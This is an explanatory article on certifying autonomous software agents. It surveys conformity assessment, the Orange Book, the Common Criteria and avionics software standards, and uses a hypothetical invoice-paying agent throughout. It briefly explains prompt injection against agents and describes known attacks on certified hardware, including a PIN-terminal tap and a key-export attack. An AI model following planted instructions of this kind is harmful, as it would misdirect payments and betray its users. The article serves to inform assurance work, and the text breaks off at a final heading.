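# Certifying and validating autonomous software agents: institutions, requirements and historical precedents

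## What it means to certify software that acts on its own

Certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the maker, that a product, an organisation or a person meets a stated standard. Toasters, aircraft, factories and food inspectors all have such certificates. Legislators, insurers and standards bodies are now trying to extend the practice to software agents. These are programs, usually built on an AI model, that choose and carry out a series of actions through other software with little step-by-step human direction. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) lists agents that issue refunds, screen job applicants, deploy code and trigger payments. The EU's AI Act already applies product-style checks to some AI systems, and certificates specifically for agents have appeared since 2025.

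Testing, inspection, audit and certification against a standard are together called conformity assessment. The common vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that publish most of the rules for this work.

### Verification, validation and certification

Verification is checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation is checking that it does what its users and the public need in real conditions, which includes checking the requirements themselves. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, made a similar distinction in its 2002 guidance *General Principles of Software Validation*. Under that guidance, testing is one of several verification activities, and good test results support a conclusion that software is valid but are not enough to establish it.

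The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 shows why the difference matters. NASA's *SWE-055*, the entry on requirements validation in the agency's software handbook, traces the loss to a ground software file that supplied trajectory data in English units. By the handbook's account the file followed its requirements, while the interface documentation called for metric units. A check of the software against those requirements would have passed. (ISO and IEC use the same two words for checks on claims: validation for claims about a future use, verification for claims about things that have already happened. Software engineers mostly keep to the older sense.)

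In an audit, the auditor gathers records and other information and judges how far they show that the requirements are met. Certification is a statement that they are met, issued if the evidence is good enough. When the maker issues the statement itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration; self-certification is the more familiar name, at least where a false statement carries penalties. A check by a consultant who acts for the maker and under its control counts as the maker's own, so the result is still a declaration. Accreditation is a formal finding that an assessor, the person or body doing the examining, is competent and impartial. A certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee, and the body that issued it can suspend or revoke it.

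### The chain of roles

A certificate depends on a chain of organisations. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, gives an example from American workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires products used at work to meet safety requirements. Private laboratories examine the products. OSHA recognises the laboratories, holds them to the ISO/IEC standards for testing and product certification, and audits them. OSHA is therefore both the regulator and the scheme owner, the body that sets the programme's rules. In other programmes a trade association, a large purchaser or the certifier itself owns the scheme.

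The chain starts with whoever writes the standard, and a narrow standard limits every later step. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a standard for coffee pots that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not of the heating element. A pot could meet it and still be dangerous. They also prefer standards that state how a product must perform (a pipe must withstand a given pressure) to standards that fix its design (a pipe must be copper, of a given gauge), because a design standard excludes better designs. Applying a performance standard to agents requires someone to be able to measure their performance.

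For some products, EU law relies on notified bodies, which are assessors authorised by a member state. Recent US laws and bills provide for independent verification organisations, which a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems. Some regulators also delegate approval findings to the maker's own staff. Accreditation bodies check assessors and check one another through peer review. Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026) reports that it took over the work of the two older international accreditation organisations on 1 January 2026.

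The maker usually pays the assessor. This is the weak point in certification, because an assessor that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient one. Impartiality rules and accreditation exist largely to counter the pressure to be lenient. Buyers, insurers and regulators rely on the certificate, as do people who have no contract with anyone involved, and most of them have no say in choosing the assessor.

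Enforcement means acting against products that fall short, and it depends on information gathered after the sale. The US Federal Communications Commission requires private certifiers of radio transmitters to retest samples of certified products and report each year. Carnahan and Phelps consider a maker's declaration generally sufficient where failure would do little harm and penalties and recalls work.

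The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025), in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, counted over 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, the business of evaluating whether AI systems are trustworthy. Independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of that market.

### Products, organisations and people

A product certificate means that the samples or versions examined met the standard, within a stated scope. It does not cover properties that the standard leaves out. A management-system certificate means that an organisation's documented policies meet a standard, such as ISO 27001 for information security, and that auditors have found that staff follow them. A company that holds one can still sell a bad product. A personal certificate means that someone has shown the skills for a job, for instance by passing an exam in food safety,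 but it is weak evidence of how well they will do the job on a given day.

Buyers of agents can easily mistake a company's certification for certification of its product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents. Only five lacked a documented compliance standard, but the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23 and no internal safety results for 25. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which automate business tasks, had security and privacy certifications and had undergone an outside penetration test, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results of that test. Many of the 30 agents may have undergone unpublished tests, but a buyer cannot tell from the certificates alone.

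### What an agent consists of

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that include one or more AI models and take actions in an environment. For certification, it helps to list the parts: a model, its instructions, the tools it can use, the permissions attached to those tools, and the setting it works in.

A hypothetical invoice agent, similar to the accounting agents that Nannini and colleagues describe, matches supplier invoices to purchase orders and pays up to $10,000 without human approval. It runs at 2,000 firms and makes about 500 payments a month for each, or a million in total. Its vendor rents the model from an AI developer. The instructions cover how to match an invoice and when to refer one to a person. The tools are an email reader, a link to the accounting system and a link to the bank. The $10,000 limit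 is a permission. The setting is each firm's own suppliers, records and staff. If the vendor added a tool that can edit suppliers' bank details, the risk would change considerably even though the model stayed the same.

Autonomy is a separate design choice. Feng and colleagues grade it by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, who can only watch and press an emergency stop. The firm's staff are approvers above $10,000 and close to observers below it.

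Measurements support the view that an agent's performance depends on more than its model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks in one harness (the software that assembles the model's context, passes on its tool calls and determines when to stop) and 55.4% in another. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), the agreement between different harnesses' rankings of the same models ranged from 0.85 on one benchmark to 0.15 on another, with wide uncertainty around the low figure.

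*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), however, cites a large study by Gringras of six leading models in four deployment configurations. The surrounding software had only small effects on measured safety when the test format stayed constant. This is somewhat reassuring for an assessor who wants to reuse a model's safety results, but less so for one assessing the invoice agent, whose most likely failure is incompetence, such as paying the wrong bill.

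### Why agents strain certification

A conventional payment program accepts fields in a fixed format, and a tester can work through the permitted values. The invoice agent reads whatever suppliers send, including scans, credit notes and emails about new bank accounts, so nobody can list the cases in advance. Some senders also want the agent to fail. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, hoping the model will follow them. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses of this type in two of the five browser agents they examined. Ordinary device software has a bounded set of inputs, and the FDA remarked that a developer cannot test even that forever.

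Software updates caused problems before agents existed, and agents make those problems worse. The FDA attributed 242 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures, and 192 of those to defects introduced by changes made after the product first shipped. The makers of those devices generally controlled the changes themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that developers normally test a new version of a software component before choosing to adopt it, whereas the provider of a hosted model can change the model's behaviour without changing its version or address.

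*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that none of nine providers published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model customers reach is the one described in the provider's safety documents. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models since May 2024. Six of the nine providers also had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside evaluation. The study used only public information, so an assessor with a contract might learn more. All nine providers did offer dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, and the invoice agent's vendor could insist on one. That would remove part of the problem, but changes to safety filters or request routing can still alter behaviour under a fixed name.

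Each customer's configuration creates a different system to certify. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent on a business platform as built jointly by the platform's provider and the customer, neither of whom fully controls or sees what the other contributes. The invoice agent has 2,000 customers, each with its own accounting system and approval rules. A certificate for the vendor's reference version may not exactly match any of their configurations, and 2,000 separate assessments would cost far too much. The workable approach is probably to certify a permitted range of settings and void the certificate for any configuration outside it.

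Customers also run copies of the same agent, so they share its errors. If the agent gets one payment in 10,000 wrong, it makes 100 wrong payments a month across all customers, but the average firm sees one every 20 months and has little reason to suspect a pattern. Errors can also be concentrated. If an update makes the agent misread a common invoice template, it will misread that template at every firm that receives it, starting on the same day. The agent makes about 33,000 payments a day across all customers.

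*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that when copies of one model answered 50 forecasting questions, their errors correlated at about 0.68. The usual formula for the number of independent judgments in *n* correlated ones is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation. At 0.68, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judgments, and 2,000 copies to only about 1.5. The correlation may well differ for invoices, but the formula shows that extra copies add little reassurance once they share a fault.

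Using a second model as a cross-check helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often. This also affects assessors, many of whom use one model to grade another. In the same experiments, grading models overrated models weaker than themselves by marking shared mistakes as correct.

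Uniformity does have an advantage. Nearly all the agents in the Index are built on three families of models, so evaluators can concentrate on those, and one fix to a model can reach every copy of it.

### Safety cases and operating scope

Where no detailed standard exists, a maker can offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the invoice agent, the main claim might be that no firm will lose more than a stated sum before someone notices. Supporting claims would be that the bank link rejects any payment over $10,000 whatever the model produces, that a person telephones the supplier before any change of bank details, and that a daily cap limits the total. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a code review, call records or the log of a drill. The assessor then looks for weaknesses in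 the argument. A fraudster who splits a false $50,000 bill into six stays under the payment limit, so the safety case depends heavily on the daily cap.

A safety case suits new technology because it does not require a ready-made list of tests. But the maker writes the argument and picks the evidence, so its reliability depends heavily on the assessor's skill and willingness to object.

Any certificate for an agent also needs an operating scope, meaning the tasks, tools, permissions and conditions it covers. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes formally specifying the permitted actions, the subject areas, the properties that must hold in every run and the applicable regulations. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues for certifying each task separately, so that permission to compare products does not include permission to pay for them.

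Feng and colleagues propose that a third party certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The certificate would lapse when the model, prompts, tools or environment change, though recertification could be faster for minor changes. Someone would have to decide which changes are minor and, if the model is rented, first find out that it has changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers for disclosure or re-evaluation: a new capability, a measured drift in behaviour, or the replacement of a component.

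### Five questions for any regime

Certification regimes for software have ranged from military security grades to laws on AI auditors. They differ in how they answer five questions, each of which applies concretely to the invoice agent.

1. What evidence does the regime demand? It might accept the vendor's policies, or require test results, a safety case or records of real payments.
2. Who pays the assessor? If the vendor does, something else has to protect the 2,000 firms and their suppliers from a lenient one.
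3. What happens when the software changes? The vendor may rewrite an instruction on the same day that the AI developer replaces the model.
4. Who can revoke the certificate, and how quickly does the news reach the firms that rely on it? At 33,000 payments a day, a week's delay covers more than 200,000 payments.
5. What does it cost in time and money? An assessment that takes six months may end with a certificate for a version that nobody runs any more.

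## Government security grades for computers, from 1970

Government evaluation of commercial computer products began with the US military's handling of secrets. The Department of Defense had protected classified data by locking the whole computer in a vault, but in the 1960s it started buying computers that many people could use at once from separate terminals. On a shared machine, often only the operating system prevented users without a security clearance from reading classified files, and there was no agreed way to judge whether an operating system could do this.

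### The Ware Report

In 1967 the department set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Its findings, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), became known as the Ware Report. The task force concluded that existing technology could protect secrets if every user had a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal, but not if uncleared people shared the machine. This was because verifying that a large software system contained no errors was virtually impossible, and designers changed such systems frequently. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts that the Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted a machine that cleared and uncleared people could share, because only a few of its missions were secret.

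The task force proposed certifying each system at several points in its life. Before and during construction, a team independent of the designers and future users would test the hardware and software safeguards. After installation, inspectors would check the equipment again, along with the staff's procedures and the site's physical security. The system would be recertified at intervals and after malfunctions, repairs or modifications. Operators would report every hardware or software change to the certifying authority, and large changes would require new tests. The task force was wary of certifying only part of a system because it was not certain that tests could show the boundary with an uncertified part would hold.

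Later programmes adopted only some of this. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) classifies the Orange Book and its successors as certification of designs, with no check on the installed system. For the invoice agent, a design certificate would cover the vendor's reference version, while an installation certificate would cover the bank link, approval rules and staff procedures at one of the 2,000 firms.

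### The Orange Book's classes

During the 1970s the Department of Defense paid contractors to develop secure operating systems. Late in the decade Steve Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, shifted its strategy to publishing criteria and grading commercial products against them. An evaluation centre opened in 1981 at the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for protecting classified information. The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* came out in August 1983 and became known as the Orange Book because of the colour of its cover. The department reissued it as a formal standard in December 1985.

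The Orange Book had seven classes, and each class above D included the requirements of those below it. The counts in the table come from Lipner's yearly figures and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | Main demands | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that failed to reach a higher class | none listed |
| C1 | Users log in and can restrict access to their files | 1 |
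| C2 | Individual accountability, an audit log, no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels on data, and access rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy, a structured design, a search for hidden leaks | 6 |
| B3 | A security core that checks every access and is small enough to analyse | 5 |
| A1 | The functions of B3, plus formal verification of the design | 4 |

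On a C2 system, the owner of a file could grant or refuse access to individual users. The system kept a protected log of logins, file openings, deletions and administrators' actions. It also had to clear storage before another user could read the data left in it.

Systems graded B1 or higher enforced access rules that a file's owner could not override. A program running at the secret level could read an unclassified file but could not write to one, which prevented careless users and malicious programs from copying secrets into unclassified files. B2 extended these rules to everything in the system and required vendors to look for covert channels, which are indirect routes around the rules. For example, a secret-level program might send a message by changing the amount of free disk space that an unclassified program can see. The Department of Defense considered a channel of more than 100 bits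 per second too fast for a secure system, since many terminals of the time ran at about that rate. It accepted channels below one bit per second for most uses.

A1 required the same functions as B3, but the vendor also had to write the security policy and the design in a formal language and prove mathematically that the design complied with the policy. The vendor then had to show informally that the actual program matched the design. Early drafts of the Orange Book included a class A2, with formal verification down to the source code, but the published version mentioned this only as a future possibility.

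### Evaluators and vendors

The government paid the evaluators, so a vendor first had to persuade it that a product was worth evaluating. According to *Trusted Product Evaluation* (1988), the National Computer Security Center's guide for vendors, an application included market projections and a list of government needs that the product would meet. If the centre accepted the product, its staff advised the vendor during development and estimated the class the product might reach. The formal evaluation began only when the design was final, and the vendor could not develop that release further until the evaluation ended.

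The evaluators read the design documents and source code, reran the vendor's tests and added attacks of their own. They had to devise at least five attacks for a C class and 25 for A1. The department expected the testing to take one to three months for a C class and three to six months for A1. Ross Anderson, one of the Cambridge researchers, writes in his textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* (2008) that the whole process could take two or three years.

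Vendors who had followed the drafting of the criteria thought they knew what evaluators would want. One draft had named example products for each class, including IBM's RACF, an add-on for mainframes, as a candidate for C2. The published version omitted the examples, and in 1984 RACF received only C1. According to accounts from the time, RACF did not clear storage before reusing it, because IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the machine too much. A competing product did clear it and received C2.

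Other disputes had less to do with the text of the criteria than with who applied them. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, but the teams of evaluators were new. Evaluators and vendors argued over whether a channel between two programs counted as a "named object", and over how much to log the actions of operators who had physical access to the machine. A 1988 entry in the online forum that evaluators and vendors used defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

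By the mid-1980s, evaluators also wanted full design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required little design documentation at those classes. Vendors hired people to write the documents for the evaluators, and the vendors' own developers did not use them. Lipner, who reviewed drafts of the Orange Book, lists excessive documentation among the programme's unproductive approaches.

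### What a high grade cost

LOCK, a government-funded project to build an operating system that met or exceeded A1, ran from 1987 to 1992 and cost about $23 million. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) breaks down the project's labour by type of work, using audited time sheets. Designing, writing and unit-testing the security-critical software took 64,448 hours. The formal specifications, proofs and related checks required for A1 took another 37,581 hours, adding 58% to the labour on that software. High assurance raised the labour for all of LOCK's software by 26%, including the extra checks on the encryption software.

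These figures understate the cost of an A1 certificate, because LOCK never completed an evaluation. Secure Computing, the young company that had taken over the project, could not risk the cost of rewriting its documents to suit whichever evaluators it was assigned. Instead, it gave the documents directly to customers, who used them to support their own decisions to approve the system.

The formal work looked for flaws in the mechanisms that kept classification levels apart, and it found 68% of the known ones. But LOCK itself was too unreliable for serious use. Its successor, the Standard Mail Guard, carried email between secret and unclassified networks, and the company tested it much more heavily than LOCK. Over 90 days, all the teams found about 205 flaws in the guard, including 39 found by the formal assurance team. Only 24 of the 205 concerned the separation of classification levels.

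The mathematicians had also proved a property that conflicted with the guard's purpose, which was to move messages between levels. To do this, the guard's software had to bypass the rules that kept the levels apart. The early proofs showed that the system enforced those rules except where privileged software bypassed them. Smith considers these proofs irrelevant to the guard's security until a later release extended the formal policy to cover the guard's work. In the terms used earlier, the team had verified the system against requirements that nobody had validated for this use.

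### Why few high-grade systems sold

The NSA's centre expected vendors to start at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build the B2 to A1 systems that the military really wanted. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Honeywell's Multics and SCOMP, had completed an evaluation at B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system that year because too few customers wanted it. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers, and then gave it to a security consultancy that Walker had founded.

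Outside the military, hardly anyone needed data labelled by clearance level. Even military users struggled with the rules. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with secure email, a system built on them was almost unusable, and the exceptions needed to make it usable weakened the theory behind it. High-grade systems also cost more than a vendor's ordinary products, ran more slowly, and often could not run familiar software.

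Delay made these problems worse. According to Anderson, evaluated products were usually one or two generations behind the current commercial ones. Smith calls LOCK "a solution looking for a problem". Its designers had assumed text terminals connected to a central machine, but by the time the follow-on work ended in 1991, offices were buying networked personal computers.

A rating applied only to the exact hardware and software configurations the centre had listed, so a new release was initially unrated. For classes up to B1, the centre trained some of the vendor's own staff to certify that changes preserved the protections. This early form of delegation avoided a full re-evaluation of each version.

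The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) still found the evaluation of finished products very time-consuming. It recommended that independent experts review a product's design first, and that evaluators judge the finished software in use, with the help of incident reports. New versions could then reach the market promptly, but the council acknowledged that the earliest customers would be using security mechanisms that nobody had fully evaluated. An agent that changes every few weeks presents the same choice between prompt release and full evaluation, and if it makes payments, the risk to early customers could be considerable.

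The government meanwhile settled for a lower grade. A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Completed evaluations rose to 17 in 1994, and nearly every major commercial operating system that a government customer could buy had a C2 rating. It is less clear how much safer the ratings made customers. In the National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004), one panellist says of C2 ratings that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't". Lipner notes that the features C2 required are now common, but leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

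### The Common Criteria

The NSA's centre accepted only American vendors. European governments responded by writing their own criteria, so companies that sold in both America and Europe had to pass two evaluations. In the 1990s, governments agreed on the Common Criteria, which replaced both sets.

The Orange Book had tied fixed security functions to fixed amounts of scrutiny. The Common Criteria separate them:

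- A *protection profile* lists the threats and security requirements for a type of product, such as a firewall or a smart card, without reference to a brand.
- A *security target* sets out the claims for one particular product. It often adapts a protection profile.
- An *evaluation assurance level*, from 1 to 7, indicates how thoroughly assessors examined the product. Level 1 needs only functional testing, while level 7 needs a formally verified design as well as thorough testing.

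A high level therefore means that assessors examined the claims in a product's security target more thoroughly, not that the product resists more attacks. (Aviation assigns its assurance levels by how much harm a failure could do.) In 2008, level 4 was the highest that commercial products commonly reached.

Anderson compares three protection profiles that all specified an enhanced level 4. One, for smart cards, dealt largely with keeping the chip's design confidential, although most real attacks did not require knowledge of the design. Another, for cash machines, omitted problems that were already well known. The third, for German health workers' cards, analysed physical tampering and other attacks in detail and matched a protection to each. A buyer could not have told the three apart by level alone.

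The Orange Book's bundles of requirements were simple. The National Research Council had argued that a few fixed ratings give vendors clear targets, spread costs over more customers, and let evaluators gain experience with similar products. But the bundles gave no credit for designs outside the fixed classes, including some that suited businesses better.

A vendor now chooses and pays a licensed private laboratory to evaluate its product. A government body issues the certificate based on the laboratory's report, and can withdraw the laboratory's licence for poor work. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and they report that stricter laboratories complained of losing business. Evaluation was still expensive. Oracle's advertising claimed that each of its fourteen security evaluations represented a million dollars of extra investment.

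Member states recognise one another's certificates, except at the highest levels or where a state invokes national security. By 2015, 17 countries carried out evaluations and nine more accepted the results. This saves vendors from repeating evaluations, but a lenient laboratory in one country can affect buyers in all the others.

### Certified products under attack

Murdoch and colleagues at Cambridge examined terminals in which shoppers enter their card's PIN. The protection profile for these terminals required them to detect or resist any device added to record PINs. The Ingenico i3300 had a compartment at the back with room for such a device. A criminal could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. Criminals were attacking the terminal in similar ways before the team published its results.

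The terminal's advertising presented it as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it, but no government body had certified it. The British banks' association, which ran the approval scheme, used the word "evaluated", and vendors could tell customers that their terminals were certified. The researchers could not learn the laboratory's name and were refused a copy of its report. The case is therefore weak evidence about full certification, though it strongly supports the view that a scheme needs someone to police the use of its name.

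IBM's 4758, a tamper-resistant device that banks used to protect cryptographic keys, was certified at the highest level of FIPS 140, a related US standard. Its hardware had temperature sensors, X-ray detectors and several layers of tamper-detecting mesh. The evaluation did not cover the banking software that ran on the device and controlled who could extract keys.

That software protected strong 112-bit keys but, for compatibility with older systems, also allowed weak 56-bit ones. Attackers had the device generate two weak keys and found both by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001. They then joined the two into a single 112-bit key, which the software accepted as strong. They had the device export its other keys encrypted under this key, and decrypted them all. The Ware Report's caution about uncertified parts applied here. An assessor who certifies the model inside an agent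 but not its tools and permissions risks the same mistake.

Certificates for ordinary computers were also narrow in scope. Anderson describes operating systems certified for a workstation with no network connection or removable media, a configuration few customers would want. The certificates did not cover regular security patches. In one case, an approval process forced hospitals to keep an obsolete configuration that made their computers less safe, and attackers used those computers in an early attack that flooded other systems with traffic.

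Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputes where the Common Criteria played some part, and found the approach unsatisfactory in all of them. He notes that people call him in only when something has gone wrong, but Lipner's broader history supports him. From the late 1990s, independent researchers who looked for weaknesses in commercial products found that evaluated products fared no better than others. The participating governments eventually concluded that examining design documents in detail brought no benefit, and moved to narrower lists of features with specified tests. In 2014 the US scheme stated that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

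The sec-certs project at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic has since compared certificates with vulnerability records. In their 2023 paper, Janovsky and colleagues used software to read tens of thousands of certification documents and match products to the US National Vulnerability Database. They found critical vulnerabilities even in products with high assurance levels, but some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. The link may not be causal, since researchers study popular products more closely and simple products have less to go wrong. A later paper by the group identified about a dozen certified components that at least a tenth of all certified products relied on.

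### Where certification has worked better

These schemes did give buyers and sellers a common language. A purchasing officer could write "C2" in a contract without knowing how to specify an audit log. The "C2 by '92" policy showed that a large customer could get vendors to seek certificates, but vendors would not build B2 systems because the government alone was too small a market for them. Even Anderson finds the Common Criteria useful as a list of threats to check.

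The method works best for narrow products. A smart card has a small program, a limited set of commands and a fairly stable purpose, so assessors can examine most of it. The card industry had 26 protection profiles by 2007, and one card operating system had reached level 6. Formal verification at the top levels is practical only for small products of this kind.

Even here, evaluators have certified products with serious flaws. In 2017 researchers from Masaryk University and elsewhere found that certified Infineon chips generated some encryption keys so poorly that an attacker could work out the private key from the public one. Estonia suspended the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards as a result. Given this record, a payment limit enforced by a small separate program is a much better candidate for close evaluation than the agent that proposes the payments.

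### The European scheme and the problem of updates

The European Commission adopted an EU-wide Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, in 2024, and it has applied since February 2025. It replaces the member states' separate schemes, keeps the vendor-paid laboratories and does not permit self-certification. Certificates carry one of two grades, "substantial" or "high", depending on how thorough the vulnerability analysis was.

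The EUCC deals with changes after certification more directly than the earlier schemes did. A certificate normally lasts at most five years. Its holder must watch for new vulnerabilities, analyse how they affect the product and inform the certification body, which can suspend or withdraw the certificate. A vendor can also have its patching procedure evaluated along with the product, and then release patches under it without waiting for a full new evaluation.

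This is closer to the reporting of changes that Ware's task force proposed in 1970, and it suits a vendor that writes its own patches. The invoice agent's vendor rents its model, so it would need the AI developer's cooperation to do the same.

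## Aircraft software and delegated approval, from 1982

Unlike the military evaluators, aviation regulators approve software only as part of an aircraft or its equipment, and they judge it largely by how its makers developed it. The main guidance is DO-178, first published in 1982 by RTCA, a US aviation standards body. The current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes it as ED-12C. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, accept it as a way to comply with their rules.

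Early versions of DO-178 prescribed a process. According to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, version B set objectives instead, which leave the maker some choice of method. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* describes the guidance as objectives, activities that can meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows the maker has met them.

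### From the severity of a failure to the work required

Engineers first work out the worst thing that could happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed or acted when it should not. The severity of that outcome determines the software's level, from A for a catastrophe to E for no effect on safety, according to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017).

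| Level | Worst effect of a failure | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Every condition in every decision, shown to affect the result |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | Every decision, with both a true and a false result |
| C | Major: possible injuries, or much more work for the crew | Every statement |
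| D | Minor | No set amount |
| E | None | Outside the standard |

Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software, counts 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B and 62 at C. The levels differ more in how many objectives require independence: 33 at A, 21 at B and 8 at C. Independence means that someone other than the author checks the work, but both people may work for the same company. The maker cannot trade one objective against another. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) advises applicants to satisfy every objective for the assigned level and to produce all the documents showing this.

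Traceability is the other main demand. At Level A, developers must trace each system requirement through two layers of software requirements to source code and tests, and trace each piece of code back to a requirement. Zietsman (2026) notes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code with no requirement counts as a fault in the certification even if it works correctly. If the invoice agent's payment software contained a forgotten test command that could release money, an assessor following this rule would have to object, even if the command had never caused an error.

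### The Level A test rule

Makers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. The Level A measure is modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

Suppose that a small conventional program stands between the invoice agent and the bank. It releases a payment if *A and (B or C)* is true, where A means that the invoice matches a purchase order, B that the amount is no more than $10,000, and C that a person has approved it. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

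| Test | A: matches an order | B: $10,000 or less | C: person approved | Payment released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | true | false | true | yes |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | false | true | false | no |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in A and give different results, which shows that A can change the result on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 2 and 3 for C. A decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while exhaustive testing needs 2*ⁿ*. For ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for exhaustive testing.

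Level B requires only that each decision be true at least once and false at least once. Tests 1 and 4 would satisfy it. If a programmer forgot about human approval and wrote *A and B*, the code would pass both tests, but test 2 would expose the mistake.

The four tests can still miss errors. If the programmer wrote "exactly one of B and C" in place of "B or C", all four would give the right answer. The fault would appear only when someone had approved a payment under $10,000, which the program would block. Coverage also cannot reveal a condition that nobody thought of. If the requirements omit a check on whether the supplier's bank details changed yesterday, the software can pass every test and still pay a fraudster.

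### What the levels do not measure

Rapita's table lists a maximum failure rate beside each level, starting with one in a billion for A, but these rates are not measurements of the software. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) places such targets in ARP 4754, a separate guideline for whole aircraft systems, under which flight control must fail no more than once in a billion hours. DO-178C states that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate, and no test programme could directly measure a rate that low. Level A approval therefore means that the maker followed a demanding process and that the code conforms to its requirements, and it is only an inference from the process that the software will rarely fail.

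Levy and Perl, citing earlier work, repeat the common claim that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under the standard. Because airliners fly so much, this is strong evidence that the process keeps out most dangerous coding errors. It is weaker evidence for the standard alone, because airliners also have trained pilots, duplicated equipment and investigators who study each accident.

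The claim also covers only crashes. In 2008 a Qantas A330 pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one unit had sent false data in a pattern that the flight-control software failed to filter out. The crew landed safely, so the event does not count against the claim.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with MCAS, a software function that moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. MCAS activated if a sensor showed too steep an angle to the airflow while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at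 a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, concluded that MCAS's reliance on a single sensor had met all certification requirements. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and counter it quickly, so it did not rate a false activation in normal flight as catastrophic. This assumption was consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. MCAS did what Boeing had specified and passed verification, but the requirements had not been adequately validated. A tester could have shown that the sensor reading, the flaps and the autopilot each affected the result, as the Level A rule requires, without checking whether the second sensor agreed with the first.

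The same report is also evidence against the narrower claim about software that departs from its requirements. Boeing intended every MAX to warn the crew when the two sensors disagreed, but the display software gave that warning only if the buyer had paid for an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not. The committee listed the missing alert as a contributing factor in the crash because it could have helped mechanics find the bad sensor. The claim holds only if listing a contributing factor does not count as attributing the crash to it.

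### Delegation and what the FAA did not know

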